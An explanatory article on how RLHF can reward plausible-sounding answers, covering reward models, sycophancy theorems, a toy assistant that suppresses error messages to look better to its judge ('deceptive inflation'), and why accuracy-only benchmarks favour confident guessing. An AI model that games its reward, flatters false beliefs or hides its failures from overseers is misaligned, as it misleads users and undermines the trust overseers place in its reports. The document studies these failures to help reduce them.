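# Whether rewarding plausible-sounding answers in training causes systematic chatbot failures

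## How chatbots are trained and where plausibility can earn a reward

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that produces text one short piece at a time, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of this further training, people compare the model's answers, or a second model imitates their comparisons, and the training rewards the kind of answer rated better, making it more likely. This method has made language models far more useful to ordinary people. However, a person who cannot check an answer can only judge how it reads, and so may reward one that reads well, sounds confident or agrees with the user but is not true. How much this contributes to chatbots' flattery and confident errors, and whether better engineering would prevent it, are open questions.

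### From text prediction to answers

Developers start from a base model, which they train only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly web pages. A base model holds a lot of information but isn't trained to answer questions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B produced the correct name, then continued with text about an Arizona senator, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

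Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight changes to the data collection.

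Imitation shows the model an acceptable answer but not which of two fluent answers is better, so developers use comparisons between answers to teach that.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics clear up a cold faster. How many days should I take them?" One answer explains that a course won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Another replies warmly that five days is usual and reminds the user to finish the packet. A contractor with a long queue of answers to compare picks the second, because it answers the question as asked and nothing in it looks odd unless she stops to think about viruses.

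Her choice covers one pair of answers, whereas the next stage of training needs a score for any answer the model might write, including answers that no person has read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

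Here *r* is the reward. The chance that a judge prefers answer A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70 judges in 100 choose the endorsing answer about antibiotics, a well-fitted reward model will score it about 0.85 higher than the correction. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer's accuracy affects its reward only through the judges' choices. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

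In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. The whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The symbol π stands for the chatbot in training, *x* for a prompt and *y* for its answer. The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Developers include this penalty because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a chatbot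 optimised for it without restraint ends up writing text on which the scores no longer mean much. In Lambert's version a large β keeps the chatbot near its start, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the penalty by the inverse of β, so a large β there means stronger pressure towards reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model can give only those two answers to the antibiotics question and endorses the user's belief 20% of the time. With a reward gap of 0.85 and β at 1 in the formula above, the objective's best solution raises endorsement to about 37%. With β at 0.25, endorsement reaches about 88%, which exceeds the 70% support for that answer among the judges. Shapira and colleagues prove general conditions under which this effect occurs.

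Few leading developers now stop at these steps. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert helped write in 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. It then added a round of training with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a known answer or a software test. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, with much more reinforcement learning, and merging their skills into one model. Other variants replace human annotators with an AI system, or train the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Each variant still needs a way to decide which answer is better.

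### Where the wrong answer can score higher

The contractor in the example had ordinary reasons for her choice. When contractors labelled InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, since truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so usually no one else checked a hasty choice, even though contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Contractors were generally supposed to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, but one who shares the user's mistake about antibiotics has no reason to think she lacks it. Shapira and colleagues list such shared mistakes among the likely sources of bias. A simpler source is that raters may favour the more supportive reply even when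 they know better.

When users rate answers, the person with the false belief judges the response. The user wanted a number of days and got one, and since colds clear up anyway, even a rating given a week later would probably be favourable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concedes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favour agreeable responses, and names such data as one likely contributor to the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

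Automatic checks don't rely on a hurried human, and they are hard to fool on arithmetic or working code, but they are narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, point out that a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A careless check can even reward a wrong answer over a right one. If a developer turned medical questions into a quiz and wrote a program that looked for a number of days, an answer endorsing the mistake in a question would pass, while a correction containing no number would fail. Shapira and colleagues class this kind of bias as a "specification failure", because a correctly written check would have distinguished the two answers.

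Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, usually have their effect later, when a developer chooses which version of a model to keep or release. This selection is also a form of optimisation. A benchmark of quizzes like the one above would favour the version that endorses, and one that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer can favour guessing. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after offline test results "generally looked good" and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Preference scores can also affect selection before reinforcement learning begins. Ouyang and colleagues picked their final supervised model by its reward-model score.

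Human ratings may still carry information about truth. On tasks where the answer should use only the material in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model. This comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show that the reward stage caused the improvement, but it is evidence against the claim that rewarding approval only makes models less truthful. Raters also don't always prefer confident answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they instructed contractors to reward humility.

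### Sycophancy, hallucination and reward hacking

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user in ways that compromise accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrower version, how often a model agrees with a false belief conveyed in the prompt, and exclude errors the model would make anyway. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the developers wanted the reward to measure. It is usually called reward-model exploitation when the reward comes from a reward model. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as a gap between the true objective and its proxy, where training shifts the model towards answers that score high on the proxy but do worse on the true objective.

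To call an answer sycophantic, one has to know something about the user; to call it a hallucination, one has to know the facts; and to call it reward hacking, one has to know how the behaviour arose. The endorsing answer about antibiotics is sycophantic and contains a hallucination, but it is a case of reward hacking only if a reward pushed the model towards it. The failures can also occur separately. A model that invents a court case in reply to a neutral question is hallucinating without flattering anyone, one that praises a dull poem need not state anything false, and one that pads its answers because long answers score well is hacking its reward but may be neither sycophantic nor hallucinating. Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as one of several strategies for exploiting the gap. This assumes that rewards cause sycophancy, which still has to be shown, since a base model, which nobody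 has rewarded for pleasing people, may also go along with a false premise.

### OpenAI's warning in 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Communications of the ACM. The company warned in its launch post that the system "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", a warning the World Economic Forum (2022) quoted that December.

The company gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", so if the judges missed the error in the fluent antibiotics answer, nothing else in that stage could catch it. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, misled the model because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, while the examples reflected what the human writer knew. A model trained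 on confident paragraphs by contractors who have the facts learns to write confidently even when it lacks them.

OpenAI attributed a different fault, ChatGPT's wordiness, partly to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly to over-optimisation. Its post gives no measurements for any of these causes, so its explanations are best read as the developer's informed opinion at the time.

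### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation for a given failure is that it is a design artefact, which comes from a particular faulty reward, dataset or bug and disappears when developers correct that fault. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT accepted false premises because its training data held too few prompts containing them, and they believe that deliberately collecting hard cases could reduce the failure dramatically. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed some of them to "experts". A pair of answers in OpenAI's ChatGPT launch post seems to support their view. When told that Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT agreed and added that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT, which was trained with new dialogue data, pointed out that he died in 1506. But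 OpenAI chose the example, and ChatGPT also started from a newer base model, so the new data may not explain the difference.

The rival explanation is that the failure recurs whenever training optimises answers against a judge with the same blind spot, whoever builds the system. Wang and colleagues argue for a broad version of this, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". In their account, a reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, and optimisation then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They present this as a hypothesis, but elsewhere in the same survey they call reward hacking inevitable, which a collection of fitting cases cannot establish.

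The design-artefact explanation gains support if developers correct the suspected fault without changing the rest of the training, and the failure falls back to the starting model's level and stays there under longer training. If the blind-spot explanation is right, teams with different data, reward models and algorithms should meet the same failure, and it should grow with optimisation pressure, for instance as they lower β in the formula above or draw more answers and keep only the one with the highest reward. Patching one form of the failure should also tend to bring out another that the judge misses too.

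Replacing the hurried contractor with a physician should improve the antibiotics answer under either explanation, so that result could look decisive without showing which explanation is right. Testing the chatbot on questions the physician cannot check would be more informative. Researchers also need to measure the model before any reward training, because if it already endorsed the false belief just as often, the reward did not cause the failure and neither explanation applies.

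Both explanations can be right about different failures. A program that wrongly accepts a number of days as a correct answer has a bug that someone can fix quickly. But if people generally prefer answers that agree with them, each new group of contractors will share that preference, and any reward model trained on their choices will learn it.

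## Theory: when optimising for approval increases false agreement

In the antibiotics example, training raised the share of answers endorsing the user's mistake from 20% to 88%, although only 70% of the judges preferred that answer. Shapira and colleagues explain such increases with a series of theorems linking the raters' choices to the chatbot's behaviour. The theorems are easier to follow in reverse order, starting with the effect of optimising for a fixed reward.

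### How optimisation reweights answers

Take one prompt that conveys a false belief. The starting model could answer it in many ways, each with some probability. Let *k* stand for optimisation pressure, the inverse of the β in the training objective given earlier, so that a larger *k* means a weaker penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The objective's best solution is then:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

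Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, the exponential of *k* times the answer's reward, where *k* is the optimisation pressure. It then divides by Z, the average weight under the starting model, so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows about 2.7 times when *k* is 1 and about 55 times when *k* is 4. An answer the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, so in this idealised picture optimisation only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

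Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues show that

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\; e^{k\,r})}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger weights. The equation involves no approximation and isn't special to sycophancy, since A could just as well mark long answers or confident ones.

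Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the belief, and that every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time produce this gap, which is a fairly mild bias. The table gives the resulting rate of agreement for this case and two variations.

| Pressure | 30% agree at the start, agreement earns 0.5 more | 1% agree at the start, agreement earns 0.5 more | 30% agree at the start, correction earns 0.5 more |
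|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% | 5% |

The middle column rises much less because the size of the change depends on the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones. That product is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. A model that already nearly always says antibiotics don't cure colds, whatever the user believes, is therefore partly protected, though going from 1% to 7% still means seven times as many false endorsements.

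### When a few high scores outweigh the average

Under weak pressure, the weight is close to 1 + *kr*, so the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With the 30% starting rate and the reward gap of 0.5, a pressure of 0.1 raises agreement by about one percentage point.

Under strong pressure the average score can mislead, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this reverses the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the other, which is unusually well explained, scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.15. Starting again from 30%, agreement rises to 37% at pressure 1 but falls to 13% at pressure 2, where the well-explained corrections get most of the weight. Conversely, a handful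 of very persuasive agreeing answers can increase agreement under strong pressure even though corrections score better on average.

This complicates one of the tests proposed earlier for telling a design artefact from a general problem, which was that a failure caused by the judge's blind spot should grow with optimisation pressure. Such a failure will often grow, but the theory does not guarantee a steady rise. A failure that shrinks with stronger training in one experiment may still have come from the reward.

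### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing N answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-N method the weight depends on an answer's rank. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Then:

$$\text{change in agreement} = N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(A,\; U^{N-1})$$

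As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking are likely to be selected. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the selected answer agrees unless all N draws are corrections. If 30% of answers agree initially, agreement then rises to 51% with two draws and 76% with four. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 5, because selection depends only on which answer scores highest. Rare excellent corrections can also reverse this rise. With the rewards from the previous example, agreement would reach 67% with four draws but fall to 10% with 64.

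Best-of-N is the cleaner setting for checking the theory because its equation describes the selection procedure exactly, provided there are no ties for first place. The training equation describes an optimum that real training only approaches.

### How raters' choices become a reward gap

Nothing so far explains why agreeing answers would get higher rewards. When raters compare two agreeing answers, or two corrections, the reward model learns from their choice which answer is better written or better argued. It learns directly how agreement compares with correction only from mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure rater bias on mixed pairs alone. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is zero if raters split evenly and about 0.5 if 62% choose it. They then average these values over all mixed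 pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry rule and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections.

Weak optimisation for approval can reduce agreement even when most raters prefer it, because a lopsided loss lowers the average log-odds far more than a narrow win raises it. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crudely wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower mean reward and weak optimisation reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible however large the majority for agreement.

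The reversal is less reassuring than it seems, because optimisation removes the crude agreeing answers first, and the tactful ones still outscore the corrections. Raters who punish blatant flattery may mostly be teaching the model to flatter more tactfully. In this example, agreement starts to rise once optimisation pressure passes roughly 0.1, and at pressure 1 it is 37%, up from 30%.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry rule. It requires the log-odds of A over B and of B over C to add up to those of A over C, and people are not always that consistent. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers where the bias on mixed pairs is positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model slightly favours correction. They also prove that the bias still predicts whether the reward model favours agreement or correction if it is large compared with the model's errors. For example,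 if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.28.

### Which raters would be most biased

The bias favours whatever the particular user believes. It can be positive for prompts from people who think a tax cut raised wages and for prompts from people who think it lowered them, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a dispute would not reduce it.

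If raters' bias towards agreement comes mainly from mistakes they share with users, and not from politeness, it should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who writes a mistaken prompt always shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues base their untested conjecture about such ratings on this reasoning. A direct test would show the same mixed pairs to each prompt's writer and to an independent rater, and compare the log-odds. Even if the conjecture is right, switching to independent raters would not remove the bias towards politeness or any misconceptions the raters share with the user.

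### What public reward models favour

The theorems do not show how often reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set built on quizzes of general knowledge, common misconceptions and mathematics. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the chatbot's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

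For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's position, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. For example, when the model was told to support a user who asked whether muscle can turn into fat, it replied that the user was "basically right". Three openly available reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. Agreeing answers received a higher average reward than correcting ones on about 30 to 40% of prompts, and on slightly more when the user challenged an earlier answer. The results were similar across the three reward models, so greater size did not help within this range.

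This is a substantial minority, but the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The measured gaps may also partly reflect tone, because the two instructions produced answers that differed in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that a reward model may simply favour the encouraging style. Not every prompt contains a factual mistake. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The list of prompt variants also includes one in which the user's guess is correct, and any such prompts in the count would inflate it. The reward models were small by the standards of commercial systems, whose reward models may behave differently.

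They then tested whether the gaps predict behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning and was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But it does show that gaps measured on one model's instructed answers carried over to answers another model gave without such instructions.

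They also compared that fine-tuned model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. The theory allows for an overall increase even if rewards favour correction on most prompts. Suppose the reward for agreeing is 0.5 higher than for correcting on 35% of prompts, where the model initially agrees half the time, and 0.5 lower on the rest, where it initially agrees only 5% of the time. At pressure 1, overall agreement rises from 21% to 24%, because agreement rises much more on the prompts where the model is unsure than it falls on those where it already rarely agrees. This is only one possible explanation, and a single pair of models cannot confirm it.

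### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

If agreeing answers earn too much, a developer could subtract something from their reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest subtraction that stops training from raising agreement above its starting rate:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average weight among agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average weight among correcting ones. In the main example, *m*₁/*m*₀ = exp(0.5*k*), so the penalty is 0.5 at every pressure. Subtracting it brings agreement back from 76% to 30%. When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the example with a few excellent corrections, it is about 0.33 at pressure 1 and zero at pressure 2, where training already reduces agreement.

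The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers, but not the relative probabilities of two agreeing answers or two correcting ones, so it preserves what the model learned from the reward about clarity or tone. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalised model is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so another version uses a single value for all prompts and holds agreement at its starting rate on average.

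A model that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before training will still endorse 30% afterwards. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, because otherwise it would punish correct agreement. The developer therefore has to know during training which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Both can be hard to judge when the user only implies a belief or the answer endorses it by omission, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, although others had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score.

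### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge with no preference for agreement can still reward the wrong thing if she can't see everything that matters. Chatbots now search the web, run programs and edit files, and the person rating the result often sees only the final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge in this position. The judge sees an incomplete record of what the system did, considers what might have happened, and scores the record by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She knows what she wants and chooses between records by the Bradley-Terry rule, but the training procedure treats her choices as if she had seen everything.

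With unlimited comparisons and a record determined entirely by what happened, the learned reward equals the value that events appear to have. In one example, an assistant installs graphics software in two steps. Completing only the first step is worth 1 in total, and completing both is worth 11. The second step fails half the time. A failure brings the total to −4 if the assistant reports it openly and to −5 if the assistant suppresses the error message, because the user dislikes not being told.

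If the assistant always reports openly, its average value is 3.5, halfway between 11 and −4, and the judge sees it accurately. If it hides error messages, its true average is 3. But a hidden failure leaves a record showing only the first step, as if the assistant had stopped there. A judge who considers the two possibilities equally likely values that record at −2, halfway between −5 and 1. The policy of hiding failures therefore appears to the judge to average 4.5, and training selects it over the honest policy.

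With these numbers, hiding failures earns the better rating unless the judge is more than 83% sure that a blank in the record conceals a failure. But a very suspicious judge can lead training to favour attempts the assistant shouldn't make. Suppose the second step succeeds only one time in ten. The assistant should then stop after the first step, which is worth 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a blank in the record conceals a failure would value stopping at −4.4, so training favours a visible attempt, whose true average value is −2.5.

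Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation: the system increases the judge's overestimates and thereby raises its apparent value. "Deceptive" here does not imply intent. In the second failure, overjustification, the system reduces the judge's underestimates but lowers true value in the process. Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best but is not with one that is best but does not look best. The first policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so apparent value minus true value increases, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The result also covers methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

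In simulations of the installation example, with an artificial judge, the trained assistant switched between hiding and reporting failures where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculation but is little evidence about how people judge, since they don't work out average values over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues consider their judge an optimistic simplification and expect problems at least as bad in practice.

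They also tried telling the training procedure what the judge believes on seeing each record. This produced the best policy in three of four toy cases, one of them by luck, but failed in the case where the judge was evenly split about a blank record. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal which the judge would prefer. Showing her the full record would reveal her preference.

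The contractor who endorsed five days of antibiotics fits this model only loosely. She saw the entire answer but didn't know a fact about viruses, and the theorem does not treat limited expertise or time separately. The theorem applies more directly when a chatbot claims to have checked a medical source and the rater cannot see whether it did.

### Ideal training and real training

Shapira and colleagues assume that training can adjust the answers to each prompt independently. A real chatbot uses the same network for every prompt, so rewarding agreement about colds may also change how it replies about vaccines or tax. Training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and make errors on kinds of answer that were rare in those comparisons, and strong optimisation tends to produce answers that trigger those errors. Shapira and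 colleagues accept that this could alter the predicted effect in either direction.

Neither set of theorems makes failure inevitable, even with ideal training. If corrections receive 0.5 more reward than agreement, the same pressure that raised agreement from 30% to 76% lowers it to 5%. In the second model, the system gains nothing by hiding a failure if the judge can see everything relevant. A proof cannot establish what raters prefer or how much they can see, because these are facts about people and workplaces.

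The reweighting formula also works the same way regardless of where a reward came from. A checking program that mistakenly rewards agreement will increase it just as a reward model trained on the choices of polite raters will, so growth in agreement under optimisation pressure cannot by itself show whether the cause is a bug or a human bias.

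## Theory: why right-or-wrong scoring favours confident guesses

Shapira and colleagues explain how training goes wrong when raters prefer the wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a chatbot can learn to state falsehoods confidently even when the judge never marks a wrong answer as right. Three of them work at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. Nature published a later version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

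The argument has two parts, and either could be right without the other. The first is that learning to predict text makes a base model produce some false statements even if everything in its training text is true. The second is that most tests give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, and there is little incentive to remove the errors in later training.

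### Errors from text prediction alone

Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If it never saw the date, it can't tell it from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid.

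Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid, and appear as often as they do in the training text, while the other half are false, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if someone sets a threshold, equal to one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a higher probability than that. The theorem then says:

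$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate on the left is how often the model writes something false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ is the difference between the model's total probability for statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model produces falsehoods. If the sorter accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, the model must produce falsehoods at least a tenth of the time, because it gives each accepted falsehood a probability above the threshold. If the sorter instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is zero, the model gives a total probability of one tenth to statements below the threshold. There are too few valid statements to account for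 much of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and falsehoods each make up half of the test.

Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

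If a birthday never appears in the training text, the sorter does no better on average than a coin toss, so its error rate is one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If δ is zero, the model's error rate is therefore at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would poorly predict text in which people state birthdays, so its δ would be large. The theorem therefore covers only models that imitate their training text well. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. They give the example of a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

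### Facts that appear only once

A base model's error rate on birthdays depends on how many birthdays were missing from its training text, and a method of Alan Turing's can estimate the missing share. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. A base model should therefore get at least roughly 20% of those further questions wrong.

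The exact bound subtracts the small term for valid replies, δ, and an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a bound of 20% becomes about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the allowance is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound too low to be informative.

The errors come from facts the model never saw, and the facts it saw once only help to estimate how many unseen facts there are. A model could therefore memorise every fact it saw once and still have this error rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the bound by memorising what it has seen and guessing at random elsewhere.

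The bound assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text and that each fact is independent of the others. Users who mostly ask about famous people will see fewer errors than users who ask about their neighbours.

Other hallucinations have causes that better models can remove. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts letters reliably, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that a model has never seen. Base models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and post-training removes some of these.

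If this part of the argument is right, some hallucinations exist before training with rewards begins. Rewards might then preserve them, add to them or make the model state them more confidently, but raters cannot be their original cause.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model is 20% confident of an answer. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday scores about 0.003 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under this scoring, however uncertain the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

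A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess at 20% confidence earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points on average, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
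|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalising wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. Without a penalty, the guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 60, although the guesser gave 30 wrong answers and the abstainer gave none. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser drops to 40 and the abstainer stays at 60.

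Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grader is told to give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer. The count slightly overstates the problem, because abstaining is barely relevant to some of these tests. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas.

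Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding a sentence to each question that states the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering. Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers in a similar way. Without a stated penalty, no single level of caution works best on both lenient and strict tests. With one, a model does best on every test by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. They call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds. They want to change the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside the many others that reward guessing.

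The proposal works less well if the grader makes mistakes. Language models grade several of these benchmarks and sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a grader accepts a quarter of wrong answers, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has about a 78% chance of being marked right, which is above a 75% threshold.

If the grader is reliable, the fault lies entirely in the scoring rule, which anyone who runs a test can correct. On this account, confident guessing is more a product of test design than of a blind spot in human judgement, even if most of the field uses the same faulty design.

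### From test scores to training

A benchmark influences a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it. To show that developers pay attention to these tests, Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI publications report results on many of the ten benchmarks. But a developer can reward abstention in training and still publish accuracy scores, and reported results do not show how much the benchmarks shaped the training. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) says that post-training reduces hallucination but damages calibration. He describes the work as entirely theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how many errors a different scoring rule would prevent.

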